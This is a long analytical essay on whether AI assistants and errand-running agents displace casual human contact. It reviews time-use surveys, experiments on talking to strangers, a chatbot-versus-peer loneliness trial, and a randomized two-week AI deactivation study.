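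Official figures allow a rough estimate of shopping's small share of the increase in time at home. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities*, the average person spent 24 minutes a day buying consumer goods in 2003 and 18 minutes in 2025. Travel for purchases of all kinds fell by about two minutes. If people spent all eight minutes at home instead, that would be roughly 8% of the 99-minute rise Sharkey found. The true share is probably higher, because some of the remaining 18 minutes is now spent shopping on a phone or laptop. Even if a third of it were, all at home, shopping would account for about a seventh of the rise. The bureau notes that the 2025 figures have a six-week gap in the autumn, when a government shutdown halted the survey.

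The share of people who shopped for food on an average day hardly changed, from 14.8% in 2003 to 15.1% in 2025, though some of the later shoppers were ordering online. Other kinds of shopping declined, such as for clothes and household goods, where customers were less likely to see the same cashier every week. Bank errands changed far more, with the share of people using financial services on a given day falling from 4% in 2003 to 1.5% in 2025. The average time spent on them stayed at about a hundredth of an hour because these errands are short, so a survey that measures only time can miss the loss of most of a town's conversations with bank tellers.

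The survey misses self-checkout completely because it records each person's main activity. Self-checkout has not kept people at home, and someone who scans her own shopping is doing the same activity in the same shop as someone who chats to a cashier.

The time-use figures also fit poorly with the idea that automated shops have isolated older people. Time at home rose most among adults under 35 and least among those over 55. It also rose more among people with more education, partly because they could work from home. Poorer people still spend the most time at home. Sherwood News reports that people in households earning under $35,000 spend about ten hours a day there, almost an hour and a half more than those in households earning $150,000 or more.

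In Sharkey's data, each extra hour at home was associated with 21 more minutes alone, five fewer with friends, and seven more with family. He stresses that the survey cannot identify causes, but the pattern suggests that time alone or with strong ties often replaces contact outside the home, and time with other acquaintances seldom does.

### Four public places on film

People's behaviour in public has changed too, and some of the evidence is on film. Around 1980 the urbanist William Whyte filmed a corner by Bryant Park and the steps of the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, Downtown Crossing in Boston and Chestnut Street in Philadelphia. Keith Hampton of Michigan State University and his group filmed the same places again between 2008 and 2010. *Shifting Patterns of Social Interaction* (Salazar-Miranda, Fan and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) compares 638 minutes of the old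 and new footage, using software that tracks each pedestrian.

Walking speed rose by 15%, and the share of people walking alone barely changed, from 67% to 68%. But fewer people met anyone. The researchers counted an encounter when people who had entered the scene separately, at least five seconds earlier, formed a group. The share of people entering who had an encounter fell from 5.5% in 1980 to 2% in 2010. At Downtown Crossing it fell from 8% to 1%.

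Fewer people lingered as well, though the paper's figures are inconsistent. According to its abstract, time spent lingering halved. According to its introduction, the share of lingerers fell by 14%, a figure repeated in MIT News' *Pedestrians now walk faster and linger less, researchers find*. In the detailed results, the share of people lingering in the average frame fell from 43% to 26%, or by about two-fifths. Weather may explain some of the decline, since Whyte's group filmed Bryant Park in April and Hampton's filmed it in December. But the decline appears at all four sites, and both groups filmed the other three between May and September.

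The researchers cannot say what caused the change. Higher wages may have made people less willing to dawdle. Mobile phones let friends arrange exactly where to meet, and some socialising may have moved into coffee shops. The software also cannot distinguish a chance meeting from a planned one, or a friend from a stranger asking for directions.

Shopping technology probably did not cause the change seen in the films, because the later ones were shot before it was widespread. In 2010 the Washington chain was still installing its first self-checkouts, and even by 2019 the households in Tran's study did only 4% of their spending online.

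## How a short exchange with a near-stranger affects mood and belonging

Losing chance encounters harms people only if those encounters benefited them. In the earlier formula, this benefit is *v*, the value of one contact. Psychologists have mostly estimated it by having people talk to someone and then asking them how they feel.

The usual explanation of why a nod or a chat might help is that being acknowledged by a stranger makes a person feel that she belongs, and that feeling lifts her mood. Gillian Sandstrom noticed this in herself as a psychology student in Toronto, when she was ten years older than her classmates and unsure that she fitted in. According to Michigan Public's *Why a stranger's hello can do more than just brighten your day*, she often walked past a hot dog stand and exchanged a smile and a wave with the woman who ran it, though she never bought anything. Sandstrom felt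 better after seeing her and worse if the woman wasn't there. The psychiatrist Robert Waldinger, who directs a long-running Harvard study of adult life, says in the same article that such encounters affirm that people are "seen and recognized by others".

On this account, two people need some sign of recognition, but they don't need to have a conversation or know each other's names. A purchase in which neither person looks up should not improve mood, and a rude exchange might lower it.

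### The coffee-shop experiment

Sandstrom and Elizabeth Dunn recruited 60 people outside a Starbucks in Vancouver and gave each a gift card. They randomly told some to have a genuine interaction with the cashier, with instructions, as quoted by the Bennett School, to "smile, make eye contact to establish a connection, and have a brief conversation". They told the others to be as efficient as possible, to "have your money ready, and avoid unnecessary conversation". When the customers came out, a second researcher who did not know their instructions gave them a questionnaire.

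The sociable customers were in a better mood and felt a greater sense of belonging. Sandstrom and Dunn found "initial evidence" that the difference in belonging accounted for the difference in mood. This evidence is weak because the customers reported both feelings on the same questionnaire, and being cheerful may itself make people feel a greater sense of belonging.

The sample was also small, with about 30 people in each group if the two groups were equal. At that size, a difference smaller than roughly half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary) would not have reached statistical significance. Small experiments that find an effect therefore tend to exaggerate it. The study had no group that ordered coffee as usual, so part of the gap may have arisen because the efficient customers had to be brisker than they might have liked.

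### Six days with two clickers

In their clicker study, Sandstrom and Dunn gave more than 50 people two hand-held counters each, one for conversations with people they were close to and one for conversations with everyone else. At the end of each of six days, they reported their totals and their mood online. People who had more conversations with weak ties, which here included strangers, were a little happier than people who had fewer. People were also happier on days when they had more of these conversations than usual.

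In their summary of the study, Pellicano and Heyworth add that these conversations made up 60% of people's daily social contact, and that the link with belonging was particularly strong for less extraverted people. The most extraverted people may therefore not benefit most from a brief chat.

Comparing a person with herself on different days controls for fixed differences between people, such as personality, but not for differences between days. Someone who wakes up cheerful may talk to more people, and a day off may bring both more conversations and a better mood.

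In the last experiment of her thesis, Sandstrom tested the causal direction by instructing participants to have more weak-tie interactions each day for ten days. They reported an increase in flourishing, a broad measure of how well life is going, and their loneliness fell somewhat more than the control group's. But she found no broad changes in happiness or belonging. This doesn't fit well with the proposed mechanism, in which a short exchange improves mood by increasing belonging. If a few minutes in a coffee shop can increase belonging, ten days of extra contact should have done so too. Perhaps the participants already felt they belonged, or perhaps the effect fades between conversations.

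### Talking to strangers on trains

In a well-known set of experiments, Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder randomly assigned Chicago train and bus commuters to talk to a stranger, sit in solitude or travel as they normally did. Commuters asked to predict the outcome expected talking to be the least pleasant of the three, but those who talked reported the most positive journeys.

The British Psychological Society notes that introverts enjoyed talking as much as extraverts did. It adds that each participant had only one chat, whereas a regular commuter may avoid talking for fear of having to talk to the same person every day. Epley accepts, in Chicago Booth's *Mom was wrong*, that strangers on a train may not bring the long-term benefits that friends do.

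Schroeder, Lyons and Epley repeated the experiment in *Hello, stranger?* (2021) around London, where a campaign to get passengers chatting on the Underground had provoked a rival campaign with badges discouraging it. They recruited 466 commuters at four stations, 383 of whom finished the study. Each commuter received a printed card with instructions to start a conversation with a fellow passenger, to sit with their thoughts and talk to nobody, or to do whatever they usually did. Before the journey, commuters predicted how happy, sad and pleasant it would be compared with normal, and afterwards they rated how it had been, both on scales from −3 to 3. The researchers combined the three ratings into one score.

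| Instruction | Score expected before boarding | Score reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to a stranger | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Sit alone with your thoughts | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Do what you normally do | 0.19 | 0.41 |

The commuters told to talk scored about half a point higher than the other two groups, which is 0.50 standard deviations above the normal commute and 0.55 above solitude. Psychologists usually call an effect of that size medium. These commuters also felt they had learned more, and they got no less done. Only 78% of them spoke to anyone, but the researchers included the whole group in the results, so the effect of a conversation itself may be larger.

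The result may also overstate the benefit of conversation. After hearing their instructions, 11% of commuters in the conversation group dropped out, compared with 4% in the normal-commute group and 1% in the solitude group. Those who would have disliked talking most had presumably left, although the share who finished the whole study did not differ significantly between groups.

As the table shows, people in the conversation group already expected a better journey than the normal-commute group did before anyone boarded, by 0.54 points. Afterwards the gap was 0.48. Commuters knew what the researchers had told them to do, so some may have reported the mood they thought a chat ought to produce. This explanation fits the Chicago result less well, because people there expected talking to go badly.

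Schroeder and colleagues meant to drop the Chicago instruction to make a connection and get to know someone, because they wanted to test ordinary conversation. But the card they used in London still had the instruction to try "to get to know this person a little bit", and the conversations lasted anywhere from one minute to an hour. These conversations were very different from a routine checkout exchange, such as being asked whether you have a loyalty card.

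In their second experiment, another 148 commuters imagined either trying to have a conversation or succeeding in having one. They expected a score of 1.00 if they succeeded but only 0.48 if they tried, and they guessed that only a quarter of their fellow passengers would be willing to talk. People seem to be put off by having to start a conversation, a problem that the badges in *The Nudge Effect of “Happy to Chat” Badges* address. An errand at a counter removes this problem because the customer and the cashier have to deal with each other anyway. If an agent takes over the errand, the customer loses the conversations that came with it and may not start others to replace them.

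### Greetings, thanks and a mix of people

Most exchanges during an errand are shorter than a conversation on a train. Earlier research had mostly studied prolonged interactions with close partners, but Günaydın, Öztekin and colleagues (2021) studied brief exchanges with strangers in *Minimal social interactions with strangers predict greater subjective well-being*. They found that people who had these exchanges reported greater well-being.

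Aşçıgil, Günaydın and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal social interactions and life satisfaction*, went on to study greeting and thanking people as well as conversing with them. Dolan (2023) describes their two samples in *New study highlights the psychological power of minimal social interactions*. A polling company interviewed the first, 3,266 adults representative of Turkey's population, face to face. They rated how often they greeted, thanked or started conversations with people they knew but weren't close to. The second was 60,141 people, mostly in the UK, who filled in an online questionnaire about kindness run with the BBC. They reported how many conversations they had started with strangers in the past week. In both samples, people who reported more of these interactions were more satisfied with their lives.

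The researchers also used a statistical method called instrumental variables to argue that the link was probably causal. This method requires a variable that affects life satisfaction only by changing how often people greet others, which is a strong assumption in a survey about sociability. People who volunteer for a questionnaire about kindness are also an unusual group. The study did not measure the quality of people's close relationships either, and someone with a happy home life may be both more satisfied and more willing to greet the neighbours.

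Several of the same researchers then measured both kinds of relationship in a 21-day diary study, *When close ties falter, do minimal interactions matter?* (Aşçıgil, Özer and colleagues, 2025). Participants reported each day how responsive their close ties had been and how many minimal interactions they had had. On days when close ties were more responsive than usual, people also had more minimal interactions. When the researchers put both into one model, as they had committed to doing in advance, only the responsiveness of close ties predicted happiness.

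This is the most direct null result for minimal interactions, and the researchers had good reason to hope for the opposite. It suggests that earlier diary studies may have attributed happiness to acquaintances when it came from a good day at home. But diary data still can't show cause, and close ties might be more responsive because someone came home cheerful from a chat at the shop.

However, on days when close ties were less responsive than usual, people who had at least one minimal interaction were happier than people who had none. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, casual contact helps more on such days than an average over all days would suggest.

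Using data from eight countries, Hanne Collins and her colleagues found that people who talked to a richer mix of people, such as strangers, acquaintances, relatives and colleagues, were happier and more satisfied, Michigan Public reports. This is also a correlation. But if variety does matter, extra time with a spouse would not make up for no longer meeting acquaintances and strangers.

### A fellow student or a chatbot

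Some of the people least worried about losing human contact expect AI to provide company. Ruo-Ning Li, Dunn and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can have the same effect as a near-stranger. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) describes their preregistered study, which they published in a journal in 2026. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Students in one group each texted a randomly chosen first-year student. Those in another texted "Sam", a chatbot the team designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The third group wrote a one-sentence diary entry.

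Before the study and on day 15, the students answered a standard loneliness questionnaire. Only those who had texted a person had become less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Texting the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than keeping the diary, though it did ease negative mood each day. The coffee-shop and train experiments measured mood soon after a single exchange, and a better mood that day does not necessarily lead to any benefit two weeks later.

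Sam failed even though its messages contained more empathy than the human partners' did. Students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards a person, and Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it in order to feel that they matter. If so, people may benefit from acknowledging others as well as from being acknowledged, as when a customer asks after a cashier's bad back.

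The human partners had some advantages besides being human. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. Each partner was also a student at the same university who might become a friend, and a third of the human group exchanged contact details at the end. The study is therefore better evidence of how an acquaintance begins than of the effects of passing contact, such as a nod in a queue. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, and Dunn thinks AI companions might still help more isolated people, such as some older adults.

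The trial can't show what people lose by using an agent to reorder tablets, because that agent doesn't offer company. It does suggest that making the agent chattier would not make up for the loss.

### A friendlier visit and a missing visit

Most of these experiments, like the coffee-shop study, compare two ways of behaving around other people. An agent removes the encounter, and many such encounters involve almost no talking.

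Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent takes over four trips to a counter each week, and that the customer would have chatted on one of them. She loses one conversation and three routine transactions. The coffee-shop experiment gives some idea of the conversation's benefit, at least for someone who has just been told to be friendly, but not of any benefit from the routine transactions. Multiplying its result by four would assume that she chats on every trip.

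The London study comes closest to testing the loss of routine contact, because it told one group not to talk to anyone. That group reported a score of 0.35, against 0.41 for people who travelled as usual, a difference that was not statistically significant. But only 14% of participants regularly talked to other commuters, so the instruction changed little for most of them. An AI agent that handles transactions people already complete in silence may likewise take away little that they would notice.

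Using an agent might even spare people something unpleasant. Quoidbach and colleagues (2019), whose work Schroeder and colleagues discuss, repeatedly asked people how they felt during the day and found that those who were with strangers were less happy than at the previous check. They concluded that interactions with strangers are unpleasant on average. Schroeder and colleagues object that the data could not separate talking to strangers from merely being near them, for example in a doctor's waiting room. This is a good defence of conversation, but it doesn't much help the argument about agents, because an agent that saves someone a trip also removes the time she would have spent near strangers.

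The other gap is in evidence about long-term effects. The coffee-shop study measured mood as customers left the shop, and the commuter study measured it after one journey, but an agent could change someone's routine for years. The benefit of a daily chat might fade as the novelty wears off, or losses too small to detect after one skipped errand might add up over months. The longest trials covered here lasted ten days and two weeks, and both added human contact. No published experiment seems to have taken away people's ordinary errands for months and tracked how they felt, though *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* took away people's access to AI.

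### Lockdown, autistic adults and people who live alone

Covid-19 lockdowns cut people off from casual contact for weeks or months, but also from friends, work and much else, so researchers can't use them to isolate the effect of no longer talking to a cashier. The lockdowns did let people notice which contacts they missed.

Pellicano and Heyworth interviewed 95 autistic people, 79 of them adults, mostly in Australia, in May and June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many were relieved at first that they no longer had to make small talk or hide their autistic traits to fit in, which one called "just really exhausting". Another said an enormous weight had lifted.

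The person worn out by small talk also listed appointments among the stresses that went away during lockdown. An AI agent that books appointments and makes phone calls could bring some of that relief without a lockdown.

The relief did not last, and interviewees were surprised to find that they missed classmates, colleagues, dog walkers and café staff. One, who works with an assistance dog, had always found strangers' questions about the dog maddening, and now missed even those. Interviewees liked that these encounters were short, predictable and low-pressure, and that they could choose when to have them. Some made up for the loss by talking more to neighbours, and one started going to the corner café almost every day. This is evidence that people can replace lost casual contact, though the café was still an option because it had stayed open for takeaways.

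Pellicano and Heyworth recruited through social media and had no comparison group, so the interviews can't show how common these feelings are. They do show that one person can both want less contact and value casual contact. Someone like this might gladly let an agent phone the electricity company but still want to buy coffee from a person who remembers her cup, which is possible only while the café keeps staff at the counter.

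People who live alone probably lose more when casual interactions disappear. One interviewee who lives alone said that talking to students and colleagues at work was "pretty much enough" company, and found lockdown difficult without it. The benefit of extra interactions also seems to level off after a moderate number, so the first few would be the most valuable.

Casual contacts can also provide practical help. Michigan Public describes Anannya Dasgupta, a professor who lives alone in Chennai and hired a new driver for several hospital visits. When she was admitted for surgery, he parked her car at her flat, collected her afterwards and phoned a few days later to ask how she was. She had close friends in the city but did not see them every day. None of the experiments above specifically recruited people who lived alone, so the evidence for this group is mostly stories like hers and the finding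 about days when close ties fall short.

### Friendliness as a job demand

The coffee-shop researchers measured customers' mood but not the barista's. For a customer, being friendly is optional and takes a minute. A cashier who serves 200 people a day and chats cheerfully with each for half a minute spends 100 minutes of the shift doing it, and some of those people will be rude.

Psychologists use "emotional labour" to mean the effort of showing the feelings a job requires. Its strain comes largely from the gap between the feelings a worker shows and the ones she has. Alicia Grandey, an organisational psychologist, and her colleagues argue that employers should not enforce "service with a smile". Science News' *Why enforced ‘service with a smile’ should be banned* suggests that customers mostly remember a good shopping trip for other reasons, such as a fast queue or a useful answer. Grandey's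 team accepts that displaying feelings may be a core part of some jobs, such as childcare or nursing, where the gap is likely to cause less strain than it does for a barista.

The value of a contact should include both people's experience of it. A chat that cheers up a customer but wears out a cashier may be worth little overall, and a cashier may be relieved if agents take over the dullest or angriest transactions. This also complicates plans to protect casual contact by ordering staff to be chattier, since the customer would be acknowledged by someone who had no choice.

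But some workers value the contact. One of the autistic interviewees ran a small business refilling vending machines, and their social life consisted mostly of greeting people on those rounds. In Lagos, the psychiatrist Maymunah Yusuf Kadiri has bought fruit from the same woman for eight years. Their daily chats became a friendship, and Kadiri helped her open a bank account and advised her about her health.

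## Whether time saved by AI goes back to other people

A lost chat with a cashier matters less if the customer spends the saved minutes with a friend. In the earlier formula, *r* is the share of lost contacts that others replace. This share is low under displacement and high under time reallocation, in which people use the time a technology saves to be with each other.

### What each hypothesis predicts

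The hypotheses make opposite predictions about someone who relies on AI and suddenly loses access to it. If AI has been displacing people, she will have more contact with others because she will ask a colleague or her sister for help instead. But if AI has been saving her time that she spends with others, she will see less of them because she will have to do the chores herself. Both can happen to the same person. For example, she might ring her sister for a recipe and later that week cancel a drink because a report took all evening. An experiment that counts all her contacts measures the net effect.

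Gershuny (2002), in *Web-use and Net-nerds*, offers a way to predict how a new technology will affect people's time. People can reach a final result, such as a meal or an evening's entertainment, by different chains of activity. A woman who wants a sandwich can grow wheat, mill it and bake the bread herself, or she can buy the sandwich in a café. If a new technology shortens the chain, the effect on her time depends on how much more of the result she then wants. If she wants a fixed amount, she has time left over, as societies did when they needed fewer hours to produce food. If she wants much more, she may spend longer on it than before, as people did with entertainment once they had radio and television at home.

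Making prescriptions easier to renew doesn't make people want more blood-pressure tablets, so the amount of work stays fixed. Bargain hunting can expand because there is always another discount to find. Gershuny thought that home shopping could free time for activities unrelated to the internet.

### The same dispute about the internet

Researchers debated this question about the internet a generation ago. In *Internet paradox*, Kraut, Patterson and colleagues (1998) followed 169 people in 73 Pennsylvania households through their first year or two online. People who used the internet more came to talk less with the family members they lived with, their social circles shrank, and they became lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because participants used the internet heavily to communicate. Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001) later described the effects as "small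 but reliable" in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*.

*Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), by the same group, followed up 208 of the original respondents after three years and found that the harm had dissipated. (The 1998 analysis covered only 169 people, so it presumably left some respondents out.) The group also tracked 406 people who had bought a new computer or television in 1998 and 1999. For them, using the internet generally went with more social involvement and greater well-being, possibly because more of their friends had come online by then. But while extraverts and people with plenty of social support did better the more they used the internet, introverts and people with little support did worse.

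The Stanford political scientist Norman Nie had reported from a survey that internet users had less social contact than other people. Gershuny raised two objections. People are bad at estimating how many hours they spend on things, so questionnaires measure time use poorly. And the web may not have caused the difference between users and non-users, because people with computer skills may have been less sociable to begin with. He used diaries that a representative British sample kept between 1999 and 2001, and the negative effect disappeared when he compared people's days before and after they started using the web. People who took up the web spent more time on outings such as the cinema and restaurants, though he warned that the effects of web use were still very small.

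Nie then used diaries too, in a study with Sunshine Hillygus that Stanford GSB (2002) summarises. People who used the internet at home spent much less time with friends and family, especially at weekends, but people who used it at work did not. Nie, Hillygus and Erbring (2008), in *Internet Use, Interpersonal Relations, and Sociability*, add that people who used it at work spent less time with colleagues. Their "hydraulic" theory is that time online competes with time spent face to face, and that where and when people go online determines whom they see less of. Using diaries deals with Gershuny's objection about memory but not his objection about cause, because the studies still compare people who used the internet with others who did not.

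Neither side had an experiment that randomly assigned people to go online or stay offline. Research on AI now has a randomized experiment, and Robert Kraut, who led the 1998 study, co-authored it.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* is an experiment by Dora Zhao of Stanford University and colleagues at Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon. Zhao explained the reasons for it in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*. The team had already studied AI companions, but companionship is a small share of what people use AI assistants for, and it was still unclear how everyday uses affect well-being. Earlier experiments had mostly asked people to start using AI. By 2026 so many people used it that the team thought it would learn more by asking them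 to stop.

Between May and July 2026 the team recruited 625 American ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All of them used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84.4% said they used it most often for productivity. A fifth had never used AI for social purposes. In the chats the team collected, only 3.2% of topics concerned relationships or personal reflection.

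The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. They gave the second group a short break instead of none to make the study's purpose harder to guess and to keep dropout rates similar in the two groups. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from a phone or another browser. Participants answered five main surveys, the first before the break, and eleven short daily ones about their mood, how many people they interacted with, and how long they spent socialising and working.

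The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 | Yes |
| Daily social interactions | +0.15 | Yes |
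| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

On balance, this evidence suggests that AI use displaces contact with other people. People who gave up AI had contact with more people. If AI had mainly been freeing time for company, they should have had contact with fewer. The study also found no detectable increase in their working hours to make up for the lost help.

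The result for time spent socialising is weaker than the result for the number of interactions. Averaged over the two weeks, the 14-day group did not spend significantly more time socialising. The gap between the groups did widen significantly, by about 0.02 standard deviations a day, and the paper's abstract describes this as an increase in time spent socialising. That summary is generous, but a gradual increase is plausible because people who have stopped asking friends for advice may take a few days to start again. People may also have had more short exchanges, such as asking a colleague how to phrase an email, without spending much more time socialising.

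The break had no significant effect on mood or on broader measures of well-being. If small exchanges lift people's mood, as the coffee-shop and train experiments suggest, the break should have lifted it too. Perhaps there were too few of these exchanges, or the irritation of doing without a useful tool cancelled the benefit.

People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer became less lonely during the break than newer users did, but how long people used it each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. Long-standing account holders may also differ from newer users in ways the study did not measure.

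### How small an effect of 0.10 is

On a loneliness questionnaire with a standard deviation of ten points, an effect of 0.10 is one point. If the two groups started out equally lonely, the median person in the 14-day group would end up less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In the London train experiment, the effect on how commuters rated their journey was 0.50, though a feeling about one journey is easier to change than loneliness.

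A small average change can mean that everybody changed slightly or that a few people changed a lot. In writing at the end of the break, 42.3% of the 14-day group described little or no change in their social interactions, 41.5% described an improvement, and 8.8% described a mixed or worse experience. These answers are consistent with a benefit concentrated in part of the group, but people who noticed no change could still have become slightly less lonely.

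The figure is also uncertain. The reported probability implies a plausible range of about 0.01 to 0.19 for the effect during the break. The range for the follow-up is about 0.03 to 0.30, and it comes from fewer people and a different statistical model, so the rise from 0.10 to 0.16 doesn't show that the benefit grew.

Oddly, the effect lasted even after everyone could use AI again. Members of the 14-day group said they were still using it less than the others, which would explain the result, but the usage records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. Members of the 14-day group may have kept up the habit of asking people, or they may have come to think of themselves as people who had cut down on AI and answered accordingly.

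### Weaknesses of the experiment

By the end of the two weeks, 74.3% of the one-day group were still answering surveys, compared with 85.9% of the 14-day group. Money may explain the difference. Everyone could earn up to $22.25 for the surveys, but the bonus for staying off AI was $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day, so the one-day group had less reason to stay engaged. If the people who left were having a busy and sociable fortnight, the rest of the one-day group would look lonelier than the full group was, and the break would look better than it was. The bias could also run the other way. The researchers' main analysis relies on the assumption that the missing answers can be predicted from the recorded ones, which nobody can fully check.

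The researchers chose a sample of 625 people to detect an effect of at least 0.30, but the effect they found was a third of that size. As with the coffee-shop study, chance may therefore have inflated the result. The repeated surveys helped, because five measurements of loneliness per person are more precise than two.

If the break did nothing, a gap in loneliness as large as the one observed would still appear in about 3 out of 100 such experiments (*p* = 0.028). The team had registered separate predictions for loneliness and emotional state but did not adjust for testing both. A simple adjustment would double the *p*-value to 0.056, just over the usual limit of 0.05. However, the team predicted the direction of the effect in advance, which is a reason to be lenient. The follow-up result narrowly remained significant after this kind of adjustment.

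The team also departed somewhat from its registered analysis plan. Researchers register a plan so that they can't try several methods and report the most flattering result. This team had planned to compare the groups at the end of the break, adjusting for where each person started. Instead, it used a model that drew on every survey and added demographic information. The researchers disclose both changes and report that an analysis closer to the original plan, weighted to account for dropout, gave estimates of similar size and direction. Those estimates may not have been statistically significant, though, because a comparison at one point in time is less precise.

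All the social outcomes are self-reported. Participants knew they had given up AI for a fortnight, and a daily question about how many people they had seen strongly hinted at what the researchers cared about. The one-day break only partly disguised this. Some participants may also have made a point of seeing people because the survey kept asking.

Another problem is that the study included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People whose jobs depend on AI, or who save many hours with it, would probably have refused. They are also the most likely to have time to reallocate, so the study may have left out the people for whom that hypothesis is most likely to hold.

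The last difficulty is explaining why the break worked. Only 7.7% of the written answers explicitly mentioned turning to people for help or interaction that the participant would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for a recipe. However, participants were describing their social lives in general and may have left out an occasional question to a colleague. Slightly more answers, 9.2%, credited the improvement to more free time or fewer distractions from spending less time on a device. Another 8.5% mentioned feeling more present in conversation.

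Neither of these last two explanations has much to do with AI doing things that people used to do for one another. Both could apply to a break from any absorbing activity on a screen, and Zhao and colleagues note that people who gave up social media in earlier experiments also did more with others offline. A comparison group that gave up some other app for two weeks would have helped to show whether the effect was specific to AI. Participants had been spending at least 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, so the break freed that time, whatever else it did.

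### Where the saved time seems to go

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine where any time saved by AI goes. The savings are modest. For *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), the Census Bureau asked Americans who had used AI at work in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed without it. A quarter said less than one, and 31% said one to two. Even if these workers had spent all the saved time with other people, most would have gained two hours or less of company that week.

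Workers spend some of the time AI saves them on leisure at work. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers and found that those who had used AI in the past week worked 3.8% less time than they would have otherwise, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. People who saved more time did not produce more. They took much of the gain as leisure on the job, which the survey measured as total hours minus hours of actual work. This measure does not show whether they spent the time having coffee with a colleague or looking at a phone.

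Other evidence suggests that the saved time goes to employers. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the American Time Use Survey from 2004 to 2023 and scores each occupation by how closely its tasks match the contents of AI patents. After ChatGPT appeared, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this score was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week. The lost leisure was mostly time away from screens, such as relaxing, travelling and socialising. Jiang and colleagues argue that hours rose because AI makes each hour of work more productive and lets employers monitor staff more closely, and because many workers are in too weak a position to keep the gain for themselves.

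This would be worse for social life than ordinary displacement, because the worker loses company without getting to use the time for herself. But the scores describe occupations, not how individual workers use AI, and the survey interviews different people each year. The diaries also end in 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release.

Outside work, the best data come from home computers. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) compares the browsing records of nearly 43,000 American households in 2022 and 2024. Households that take up ChatGPT may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers used each household's 2021 browsing to predict adoption. Households that already spent a lot of time on sites that a chatbot can replace had more reason to adopt one, whatever was happening in their lives in 2024.

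Households that adopted ChatGPT because of this spent much more time on leisure sites and about as much time as before on productive tasks such as studying and looking for work. The share of their browsing time spent on games rose by about ten percentage points, while the shares spent on social media and communication sites did not change significantly. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT makes digital chores more efficient and that people spend the time they save on leisure.

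This looks like time reallocation, but to games rather than people. It isn't clear that ChatGPT freed the time. Total browsing rose while productive browsing stayed level, so the extra leisure browsing must have replaced something the data do not cover, such as phone use, television, sleep or seeing friends. The estimates are also very rough. The central estimate is that leisure browsing rose by a factor of 4.5, but the data are consistent with a factor anywhere from 1.1 to about 18. Productive browsing could have fallen by more than half without the study detecting it.

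Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, come closer to measuring social contact directly. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent longer on it each day ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their loneliness and socialising at the start. But participants chose how long to chat, and someone having a bad month may both chat more and go out less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all did harm.

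The clearest examples of AI freeing time for other people are individual stories. Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, collected some in a very large set of interviews about what people want from AI. One healthcare worker, who receives 100 to 150 text messages a day from doctors and nurses, said that AI had lifted the pressure of documentation, leaving more patience with nurses and more time to explain things to patients' families. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* describes a software engineer in Mexico who finished early enough to collect his children from school.

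Anthropic sells AI, and people who agree to an interview about it are probably more enthusiastic than most, so these stories can't show what is typical. They do suggest when saved time is likely to go to other people. The healthcare worker handed over paperwork that had kept them away from people, and no conversations were lost. The engineer spent his extra hour with his children, who are strong ties, so it would not make up for seeing less of any acquaintances.

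### From chat assistants to agents that run errands

Zhao's experiment took away assistants such as ChatGPT, not agents, so participants went to the pharmacy themselves both before and during the break. They turned to friends, relatives and colleagues for help, and might have asked them for a recipe or an idea. An agent that renews prescriptions mostly replaces contact with a receptionist and a cashier. The experiment therefore supports the concern that people will ask each other for fewer recommendations, but only indirectly supports the concern about service encounters.

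Agents may also take up less of people's attention. Using an assistant means sitting and typing, and part of the benefit of the break seems to have come from getting that time back. An agent that reorders the tablets by itself could save a trip without taking up a quarter of an hour a day. People may therefore be more likely to spend saved time with others if they use agents rather than assistants.

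Using an agent can take a lot of time, though. In *My AI agent is making me lamer*, Desai (2026) describes several months with agents that handle her inbox, appointments and personal finances. To make them useful, she first had to sit alone and teach them her calendar and preferences. One investor she quotes had sent his agent 677 messages in five days, and it had found him a podiatrist and lowered his cable bill.

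Desai had expected the saved time to go to things she loves. Instead, at ten at night, she half-watches television and asks the agent what discounts she can get. This is Gershuny's second case, in which a task becomes so easy that people do more of it.

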